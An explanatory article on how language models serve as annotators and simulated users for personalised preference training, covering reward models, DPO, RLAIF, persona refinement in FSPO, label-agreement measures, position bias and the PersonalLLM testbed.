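# Language models as stand-ins for users' preferences, and how the annotator's capability affects personalisation

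## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a user's preferences?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude learns much of its manner from comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give responses of that kind. In early systems, a paid worker usually made the choice. Developers now often use a strong language model instead to pick the response a user would prefer. In research on personalisation, which aims to make assistants answer different people differently, the model also receives a description of a particular person and chooses on that person's behalf.

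The *annotator*, a person or a language model, says which response is better. The *policy* is the model that learns from those labels. The *evaluator*, also a person or a language model, judges the trained policy's responses. How well a language model stands in for users depends on the standard used. Its labels may agree with people in general but not with one particular person, and a policy may improve according to the evaluator without its real users noticing.

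### From one comparison to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged responses from 21 language models. One participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

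The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response together make a *preference pair*, written in the literature as $x$, $y_w$ (the winner) and $y_l$ (the loser). The pair is weak evidence because the label does not record why the participant preferred the winner. They may have cared that Zuma had left office, liked the caution, or just liked a longer answer. Lambert (2025) also points out, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares the survey's title, that both responses can be wrong, since the winner only has to beat the alternative.

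*Supervised fine-tuning* comes before any of this. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text, show it prompts with good responses (from people or from a stronger model), and adjust it to make those responses more probable. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples. Somebody has to write a good response to every prompt, and there is no single right response for tone or tact. Comparing two drafts is usually easier than writing one.

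One way to use the comparisons is to fit a *reward model*. This is normally a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

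The left side is the probability that the annotator picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ for prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks Ramaphosa is 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all the pairs. For a single pair, this loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

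Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy could drift towards responses unlike anything the annotator compared, where the scores mean little.

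Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and in the gap $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself, the loss of *direct preference optimisation* or DPO:

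$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the preference pairs, and each fraction is the policy's probability of giving a response divided by the reference's. At the start the two models are the same, so both fractions equal 1 and the formula gives the preferred response an even chance of being chosen. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer, this prediction rises to $\sigma(0.1 \times \log 4) \approx 0.53$ and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. Every update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way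 round.

### Where AI feedback came from

Neither training method depends on who supplied the label, so a developer can change the annotator without changing the rest of the pipeline. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that an AI model does. How well the model's probability approximates the human's is an open question.

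The phrase "RL from AI feedback", or RLAIF, comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful text. Their annotator was a language model that was given a conversation, a written principle picked at random from a list of 16, and two responses marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers used the probability the model gave to each letter as the label, so a 60–40 judgement influenced training less than a 95–5 one. This worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the annotator reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were so close to 0 or 100 per cent that the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent.

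The AI labels, 182,831 comparisons in all, covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons. The first RLAIF annotator therefore stood in for a list of principles, while humans still judged what users find helpful. AI labels later spread beyond harmlessness. Lee and colleagues, as summarised by Liu and colleagues, reported that AI labels could match human ones on summarisation and dialogue, and Lambert now describes RLAIF as a default method.

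Price explains much of this. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, while a synthetic one costs about 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. A hundred dollars buys 76 human comparisons or roughly 9,800 synthetic ones for helpfulness. Their human figure is a rough estimate based on another project's spending on crowdworkers. The synthetic price includes writing the conversations, but labelling took $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness set because the annotator judged every pair 32 times.

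AI labels also arrive sooner. Lambert describes contracts with data vendors that run for about six weeks, and work on mathematics or code takes additional weeks to start. Bai and colleagues note that a team that changes its goals can rewrite a principle instead of commissioning new labels.

Labels from a language model are cheaper than human labels, but they have different errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data "low-noise and high-bias". People's careless mistakes vary, so many of them average out with enough data, whereas a model that favours long answers does so in every pair it labels. This should be a particular concern for personalisation, because a bias that is the same for every user can hide the differences between them.

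Developers still have a reason to use AI labels for personalisation, because suitable human data is scarce. To learn what one user likes, a developer needs many choices by that user, with a record of who made them. According to *EpiPersona* (2026), such data is "exceedingly difficult" to collect, and few public datasets hold several records per person. Those that do include PRISM and Arena, the latter collected from a website where visitors compare chatbots. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. The annotators were instructed to follow their own opinion instead of a rubric, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models to generate over a million personalised preferences.

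### People in general and one person in particular

Standard practice is *pooled training*: everyone's preference pairs go into one heap, and the policy never learns whose they are. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, write out the assumption behind it. With $u$ for the user,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

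or in words, knowing who is asking changes nothing. For factual accuracy or safety this may be reasonable. For style it often isn't, and Li and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted this way amounts to a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators always prefer the brief answer to some prompt and 30 always prefer the detailed one. The best-fitting reward model gives the brief answer a probability of 0.7. That is off by 0.3 for each of the 70 and by 0.7 for each of the 30, and the larger the majority grows, the worse the fit becomes for everyone else.

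A personalised policy takes the user as a second input:

$$y \sim \pi(y \mid x, u)$$

The response $y$ now depends on the prompt $x$ and on $u$, whatever the system knows about the person. Li and colleagues train their version with P-DPO, a variant of DPO. Their $u$ contains an identifier tied to the user's past choices and, optionally, some text about the user. A new user with neither gets the general response. Singh and colleagues put a few of the user's earlier choices in the prompt. As they acknowledge, these choices convey limited information about the user. $N$ two-way choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, so four choices distinguish at most 16 and eight at most 256.

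The information in $u$ can also be a *persona*, a written description of a person. A language model with a persona in its prompt can act as a *simulated user* by making the choices that such a person might make. This task is quite different from general labelling, because an annotator can be excellent at judging which response is better and still be poor at guessing what a particular person wants. For example, GPT-4's answer about South Africa, with its caveat, might suit a journalist who is about to print the name, while somebody settling an argument over dinner might prefer the name alone.

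### Four jobs for a strong model

A strong model usually does more than label preferences in such a project. It may also write the responses being compared, write the personas or infer them from a user's history, and evaluate the policy at the end. Singh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for several of these jobs and to write questions, while the policy they trained was the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Banerjee and colleagues, who study general preferences, used a separate model for each of three jobs.

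| Job | Singh and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | Several models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT |
| Writing personas | Seed descriptions from traits such as age and region; GPT-4o adds detail where a persona leaves a choice open | Ready-made personas from a public collection, only to vary the conversations |
| Labelling preferences | GPT-4o, with the persona in its prompt | Qwen-3-32B, without a persona |
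| Evaluating the policy | A language model following the labelling procedure; also a study with people | gpt-oss-20b |

The division matters because a gain in one job can be mistaken for a gain in another. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found this in the open training recipes of the time, which commonly took the responses for supervised fine-tuning from GPT-3.5 and the preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The labels seemed to raise win rates substantially, in some cases by more than ten points. Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4 write the responses too. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses, with no preference labels, matched or beat the two-stage recipe for every base model they tried. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a stronger model for the labels than for the responses.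 These models are now out of date, but the same flaw can arise with newer ones.

Suppose a team replaces GPT-4o with a newer model throughout a personalisation project and the win rate rises by five points. The responses could be better, the personas could be more detailed, the labels could match the personas better, or the new evaluator could favour the same kinds of responses as the new annotator. To find out what the annotator's capability contributes, the team has to relabel the same pairs for the same personas with the new model and keep everything else fixed.

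### Measuring agreement and improvement

*Label agreement* is the share of preference pairs on which the annotator picks the response that the human picked. If a model and a person label the same 100 pairs and match on 80, agreement is 80 per cent. Tossing a coin would give about 50, and two annotators who both lean the same way will match more often than that by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

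$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator picks each side. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If both annotators pick the first response half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If both pick it 80 per cent of the time, they would match by chance on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68$ per cent of pairs, and even 84 per cent agreement gives only 0.5.

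On helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues report that two people agreed on 80 per cent of comparisons (kappa 0.58) and two AI evaluators on 84 per cent (kappa 0.44). The AI evaluators agreed more often, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower. On summaries, the same two people agreed on only 60 per cent of comparisons (kappa 0.21), while the main AI evaluator agreed with one of them on 78 per cent and with the other on 66 per cent. A model that matches a person 70 per cent of the time may therefore be doing as well as a second person would. The human figures rest on just 50 comparisons per task, made by two of the paper's own authors, so each could be off by about ten points.

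An annotator can be consistent and still be wrong about what people like. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes for each helpfulness pair, and on average 92 per cent of them matched the pair's majority. This measures only the annotator's consistency.

An annotator can also agree well with users on average while failing completely for some of them. Suppose eight of ten users always want the shorter response and the other two always want the longer one. An annotator that always picks the shorter response scores 80 per cent overall but zero for each of the two who want longer responses. Evaluating personalisation therefore requires measuring agreement separately for each user.

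*Win rate* measures the trained policy. It is the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers the policy's responses to those of another model or to a fixed set of references. Sharma and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, to compare their policies with text-davinci-003, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. If the evaluator prefers the policy's response on 564 of the instructions, the win rate is 70 per cent; at 50 per cent, it prefers each model equally often. Banerjee and colleagues compared their policies with the preferred responses in existing test sets, so the same win rate means something different in each study. With a personalised policy, the evaluator also needs to be told whose preferences to apply. An evaluator that sees $x$ and the two responses but not $u$ may penalise the policy for giving the user what they wanted.

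## How are the preferences of a simulated user produced?

A simulated user usually begins as a few demographic facts. FSPO (few-shot preference optimisation) describes in detail how such facts become preference pairs. Its broadest dataset, Roleplay, consists of everyday questions such as what to cook or where to volunteer. Singh and colleagues had a language model write 30 personas for each combination of age, gender and geographic location, for a total of 1,500. Language models also generated almost everything else about these users, from their taste in films to their attitude to investment.

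FSPO also has two simpler tasks. In one, users want reviews that are positive or negative, and concise or verbose. In the other, called ELIX after the internet phrase "explain like I'm five", the easy version sorts users into five levels of education, from elementary school to expert. An annotator that knows a user wants short, negative reviews has little left to guess, but it has to guess nearly everything about a Roleplay user when it knows only their age, gender and continent.

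### From a persona to a preference pair

GPT-4o wrote the Roleplay questions. Some are questions anyone might ask, while others relate to a specific trait, such as questions about retirement for an older user.

Each question then needs two responses that people with different tastes could choose between differently. Sampling the same model twice rarely gives such a pair. Singh and colleagues measured how similar in meaning ten responses to the same question were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.96, and 0.94 at a higher *temperature*, which makes a model's word choice more random. So they had the model list several viewpoints and then write a response from each. For "How can I learn to cook a delicious meal?", the viewpoints might be watching a YouTube video, using a recipe book or taking a cooking class. Average similarity fell to 0.78, and to 0.71 when the responses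 came from several models.

The two responses in a pair therefore tend to recommend different things, so the choice between them can depend on the persona. A student and a pensioner, for example, may well choose differently between a video and a class. This also makes the data unlike much ordinary chat, where two drafts often give the same advice and differ in length, tone or accuracy.

GPT-4o also supplies the label. Its prompt contains the question, both responses and the persona, and it must reply with the identifier of one response. Singh and colleagues had found that scoring responses against an absolute rubric was noisy and inaccurate. Under their prompt, adapted from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o must still choose the best response "from a human perspective", judging quality as well as fit with the user. When the persona has little bearing on a pair, general quality can therefore determine the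 label.

In one of their examples, a 46-year-old journalist asks for a film for family night. The persona includes interests in social issues, sustainable practices and Feng Shui, and a preference for substance over presentation. *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*, a New Zealand film about a runaway boy, is labelled as preferred over a documentary about how trees communicate. That is a sensible choice for a family, but nothing in the persona rules out the documentary, and a real journalist with those interests might easily have picked it.

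### Showing each pair in both orders

Language models comparing two responses often favour one position, usually the first. Singh and colleagues therefore give the annotator every pair twice, once in each order, and keep the pair only if the same response wins both times. If GPT-4o picks the video when the video comes first and the cooking class when the class comes first, they drop the pair.

The number of pairs such a filter removes depends on the annotator. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 76 per cent of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44 per cent for Qwen 3 4B and 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A larger model does not always flip its verdict less often. On pairs of summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026)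 found a flip rate of 24 per cent for GPT-OSS-120b and 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model several times larger.

Comparing annotators is complicated because replacing GPT-4o with another model and rerunning the filter changes both the labels and the set of pairs that pass it. To isolate the effect of the labels, a team would have to train only on pairs that pass the filter under both annotators.

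The filter does remove bad labels. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four models' verdicts with the reference answers in JudgeBench, a test for AI evaluators. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap matched the reference 60 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 47 to 51 per cent, or about chance, for those that flipped. The filter therefore still leaves wrong labels on 31 to 40 per cent of the pairs it keeps.

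According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a model's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on how close the two responses are. If so, the filter mostly drops close calls, which is a drawback for personalisation because those are the pairs where a person's taste can decide the label. When one response is simply better, the pair is likely to survive with the same label for every persona, so it carries no information about who is asking.

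### Filling the gaps in a persona

Swapping the order of the responses in a pair cannot catch inconsistency between pairs. Suppose a persona contains nothing about food. In an example from Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o might prefer vegan cake recipes for this user in one pair and steakhouses for date night in the next. Both labels could stay the same when the order is swapped, yet the user's choice of cake would not help predict their choice of restaurant. A policy that learns from a user's earlier choices needs those choices to be informative.

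Their remedy is to rewrite the persona until it determines the label:

1. GPT-4o reads the persona, a question and two responses.
2. If the persona settles the choice, GPT-4o labels the pair.
3. If it does not, GPT-4o picks a response at random and adds information to the persona, so that a later annotator would make the same choice.
4. The process continues through a set of pairs with the growing persona. GPT-4o then relabels the user's pairs from the updated version.

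One seed persona is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals, often wears traditional dress to them and shares stories of her family's heritage. The question is how to start a career in digital marketing. One response recommends freelancing for small businesses and non-profit organisations, and the other recommends building a website or blog. Her love of festivals doesn't indicate which response she would prefer. In the modified persona, an extra sentence describes her as someone who "prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities", so the freelancing response now fits her better.

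After many rounds, the personas become long and miscellaneous. For example, one persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures, values long-term financial security, is interested in van life, worries about fast food and enjoys shows with dark humour.

To check the effect, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly, ten times per prompt on 100 prompts, at a temperature of 1.0. They measured how much the labels varied with *Shannon entropy*. If $p$ is the probability that GPT-4o picks the first response, the entropy is

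$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

in units called nats. It is 0 when GPT-4o always picks the same response and about 0.69 when it picks each half the time. Refinement reduced the entropy from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If every pair had the same split, that would be a change from 66–34 to 97–3. The same average of 0.13 could also come from a mixture in which GPT-4o labels four pairs in five identically every time and still tosses a coin on the fifth.

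### Truer labels, or only more consistent ones?

That measurement involved no people. It shows that GPT-4o nearly always makes the same choice when it is given the same refined persona, which would happen whether or not the added sentences resembled anybody's real tastes. For an invented user, the persona can hardly be inaccurate, because it defines what the user likes.

When a persona stands for a real person, refining it can make the annotator's labels more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose the persona settles 60 pairs out of 100, and the annotator matches the person on 80 per cent of those, or 48 pairs. On the other 40 pairs the annotator guesses and gets 20 right, so label agreement is 68 per cent. If the persona is then refined by random choice, GPT-4o repeats each of the 40 guesses faithfully, but they are still guesses. The entropy falls sharply while agreement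 stays at 68 per cent. Agreement could fall if a sentence invented for the persona, such as one about steakhouses, changed a label that had been right.

Singh and colleagues have a reasonable defence, since they weren't trying to portray anyone. They borrow *domain randomisation* from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds with randomly varied properties, so that the real world becomes one more variation. Here each simulated user is a world, and the policy has to learn the general skill of inferring tastes from a few choices. This requires users who are varied and individually consistent. The random choice also works against stereotypes. GPT-4o might otherwise give every young woman from Asia much the same tastes, whereas random picks on $N$ pairs could in principle produce any of the $2^N$ combinations.

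I find this only partly convincing as a defence of the labels themselves, because GPT-4o still interprets what the win means, even though the winning response is chosen at random.

The marketing student might have preferred freelancing because she needed money or disliked writing. GPT-4o interpreted the choice as a sign of attachment to local communities, and that interpretation can affect her labels on holidays and food. The policy therefore learns how GPT-4o connects tastes, which may differ from how real people's tastes are related.

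Personas written by language models may bias a simulation. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) varied how much of a persona came from a language model and compared the simulated opinions with three US elections and with opinion surveys. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), personas leaned further left, had more skewed opinions and became more positive as models shaped more of them. The political lean matters less in roleplay, which avoids political questions, but too many cheerful, growth-minded users could still affect recommendations.

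Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily change the labels. In a study of design preferences, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that featureless personas gave preferences "remarkably similar" to those of detailed personas modelled on real participants. FSPO's added sentences probably have more effect, since GPT-4o writes each one to decide the preference in a particular pair.

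Singh and colleagues also limited how much their simulated users could differ. They compared labels across users and regenerated data when disagreement was too high, because a policy can transfer what it learns from one user to another only if the two have something in common. This is sensible for training, but it means how much the simulated users disagreed was partly a design choice.

### Learning from a handful of choices

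Training treats each user as a small learning problem, an approach called *meta-learning*. At every step the algorithm picks a user, puts a few of their labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and holds back another pair. The policy is trained to favour the response the user preferred in that pair. Over many users it should learn to use the examples instead of memorising one set of tastes.

The best results came from IPO, a relative of DPO. Let $h$ be the log-ratio for the preferred response minus the one for the rejected response, as in the DPO loss, with the user's earlier choices now part of the prompt. Then

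$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed value of $h$ and rises beyond it. With the recommended $\beta$ of 0.005, that value is 100. The choice of loss made little difference to FSPO, whose DPO version scored within about a point of the IPO version.

In a further step, called *user description rationalisation* (RAT), the policy writes a description of the user from the examples before it responds. Singh and colleagues trained this step on pairs of descriptions, in which the preferred description was the one closer in meaning to the true persona. For the 53-year-old travel blogger, the policy inferred an interest in personal growth, human connection and nature, but not the travel blog. Its first suggestion for volunteering was a community garden.

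### The results with simulated users and with people

The policy was Llama 3.2 3B. The baseline was the same model before FSPO training, given no information about the user. GPT-4o judged the Roleplay responses for simulated users and questions held out of training.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | Earlier choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
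| Pooled training with IPO | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Earlier choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO with RAT | Earlier choices and an inferred description | 90.3% |
| Base model with persona | The true persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

The pooled policy, which had no information about the individual user, beat the base model 72.4 per cent of the time, so much of FSPO's advantage over the base model may come from training on this kind of data. FSPO's win rate was 82.6 per cent when it was given eight of the user's earlier choices, and the further ten points are a better measure of personalisation. FSPO did no better than pooled training when it had four earlier choices (72.1 per cent) or one (65.7 per cent).

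The user's wishes are easier to state in the simpler tasks. FSPO won 97.8 per cent of comparisons on the easy version of ELIX and 91.8 per cent on the hard one, which has 550 users. On reviews, with eight examples, it won 80.4 per cent for the types of user in its training data and 73.6 per cent for new combinations, such as concise and negative. RAT raised the last two figures to 92.3 and 84.6 per cent.

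Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as its examples. On 11 further questions, participants compared a personalised response with one from a baseline model. They preferred FSPO's response to the base model's 68.2 per cent of the time, and to that of a model with supervised fine-tuning on varied viewpoints 72.3 per cent of the time. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the significance test treats every comparison as independent even though each person made several.

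The drop from 82.6 to 68.2 per cent has more than one possible cause. GPT-4o judged the simulated comparisons using the same personas and procedure that had produced the training labels, whereas the participants judged by their own tastes, which no persona had defined in advance. Also, nine choices can convey only part of those tastes.

The two tests also counted comparisons differently. Singh and colleagues applied the order-swap filter to the AI evaluator's verdicts as well as to the training labels, but a participant saw each pair once and had to choose. This difference alone can produce a gap between the two win rates. If the evaluator's verdict changed with the order on 40 comparisons out of 100, and the policy won 50 of the remaining 60, the policy's win rate would be 83 per cent after filtering. It would be 70 per cent if the 40 close calls counted as half wins. The real flip rate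 could be much lower, but without it nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from people disagreeing with GPT-4o.

The human test was otherwise strict. The researchers told the base model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, like FSPO, and matched the number of viewpoints in each pair, so participants could not simply reward length or formatting. However, the questions were a controlled set of harmless requests for recommendations, and neither baseline was the pooled IPO policy. The study is good evidence that people preferred FSPO's responses to those of two alternatives, but it does not show how much of that preference came from personalisation.

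A separate test, on PRISM, used only real preferences. FSPO predicted which response a participant had preferred 82.8 per cent of the time, against 61.7 per cent for pooled IPO. This supports learning from a few earlier choices, but it doesn't validate GPT-4o's labels, because people supplied the preferences. Singh and colleagues did not evaluate written responses on PRISM because they thought its user profiles had too little detail to judge them by. *PRISM-X* (2026) nevertheless used those profiles to build simulated twins of real participants.

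### Stating the preference outright

The earlier *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) left no such gaps, because it gave the annotator, GPT-4, the preference itself. Each instruction stated one preference, for example to choose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand. The paper defined two opposite preferences on each of three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style). Combining one preference from each dimension gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ possible users.

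A larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote two responses with the same preference in its prompt, and GPT-4 picked the one that fitted the preference better. The reward model learned from four comparisons per prompt, which also included a neutral response and a negative one. GPT-4 judged only the comparison between the two responses written to fit the preference. The results of the other three followed from how the researchers had set up the responses.

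The "soup" is a way of combining preferences after training. Jang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Tulu-7B for each preference and then averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{user}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

For a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the three $\theta$s are the parameters of the policies for those preferences. When the researchers added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of possible users doubled to 16, but they had to train only two more policies.

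GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers disagreed about the best method. The soups had the highest average win rate in GPT-4's judgements, at 55.2 per cent, while a single policy trained on all the combinations had the highest in the crowdworkers', at 58.7 per cent. When the two methods were compared directly, the soups won 174 to 154 in GPT-4's judgements, and the single policy won 86 to 67 in the crowdworkers'. Both margins could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 misjudged what people wanted.

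Jang and colleagues call their approach "declarative" personalisation because it covers only preferences that somebody defined beforehand. The annotator's job is easier than in FSPO because recognising a concise answer takes less guesswork than deciding which film suits a journalist. But the approach produces a rather odd population, in which half the users want an unfriendly assistant.

### Building users from reward models

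Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, did without written personas altogether. They took ten existing reward models and defined each user as a particular mixture of them. User $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score

$$R_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \, \mathrm{RM}_b(x, y)$$

where $\mathrm{RM}_b$ is the score from reward model $b$ and $w_b^i$ is its weight for that user. Take just two reward models. One scores a brief answer 2 and a detailed answer 0, and the other scores them 0 and 3. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 scores the brief answer 1.4 and the detailed one 0.9, and so prefers the brief one. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 the scores are 0.8 and 1.8, and the preference reverses.

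The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight spreads. At very small values nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the users cluster around ten types, and at large values their tastes converge. The labels are then calculated from the weights, so they do not vary between runs, and there is no persona to refine.

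To test whether these users' preferences differed, Zollo and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts from strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They then had 1,000 simulated users pick a favourite on each test prompt. For comparison, they also simulated 1,000 users by persona prompting, and these users' preferences were "only half as diverse". With personas, one response won a majority of the votes on close to 90 per cent of prompts, compared with about half with the mixtures. At least five of the eight responses received at least one vote on roughly 30 per cent of prompts with personas and 60 per cent with the mixtures.

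That finding may not hold for annotators like GPT-4o, because the persona-prompted annotator was a single reward model built on Llama 3, which scored responses with a persona added to its input. A reward model learns to score what people generally prefer, so it may make little use of a persona. A capable chat model might distinguish the users better. The size of the difference also depends on $\alpha$, since the mixtures become more uniform as $\alpha$ rises.

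Simulated users can also easily be diverse without being realistic, so Zollo and colleagues compared theirs with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Their population scored 0.839 for representativeness, where 1 is an exact match between the distributions of answers. This was higher than any language model scored in the original survey study. However, ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored about 0.82 for many demographic groups, while the more capable text-davinci-003 scored about 0.70. The measure compares whole distributions, so a population can score well even if no simulated user predicts any particular person's answers. Zollo and colleagues offer the mixtures as a testbed for personalisation methods, much as ImageNet was for image recognition, and do not claim to simulate people faithfully.

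## Can AI labels replace human labels in training?

The idea that a language model can choose on behalf of people in general is older than simulated users, which add a persona to it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) was the first thorough test of that idea. The team at Google trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels, and people who compared the results liked the two about equally. The paper first came out in 2023 and its models are long out of date, but it is still the natural place to start, partly because it also tested annotators of different sizes.

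The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully and answering harmlessly. Human preference pairs already existed for all three, with 92,000 for summaries and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. The annotator was PaLM 2 L, the largest model the team used from Google's PaLM 2 family. The policy and the reward model both started from the smallest, PaLM 2 XS.

### From a prompt to a soft label

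For summaries, the annotator's prompt opened with instructions like those a paid worker would get, which defined a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The post and two candidate summaries followed, and the prompt ended with "Preferred Summary=". The model's next output should be "1" or "2", so Lee and colleagues took the probability of each and rescaled the two to add up to one. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.14, the label is 0.8 for the first summary and 0.2 for the second. This is a *soft label*, which Bai and colleagues had also used for harmlessness.

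The reward model learns to reproduce that number instead of a plain win or loss. Let $p$ be the label for the first response and $\Delta = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$ the gap between the two scores. The loss for one pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. A label of 0.9 asks for a gap of 2.2, and a label of 0.52 for a gap of only 0.08.

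Lee and colleagues had the model label every pair in both orders and averaged the two labels. If summary A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its final label is 0.7. Unlike FSPO's filter, averaging keeps a pair whose winner changes with the order, but it moves the pair's label closer to 0.5.

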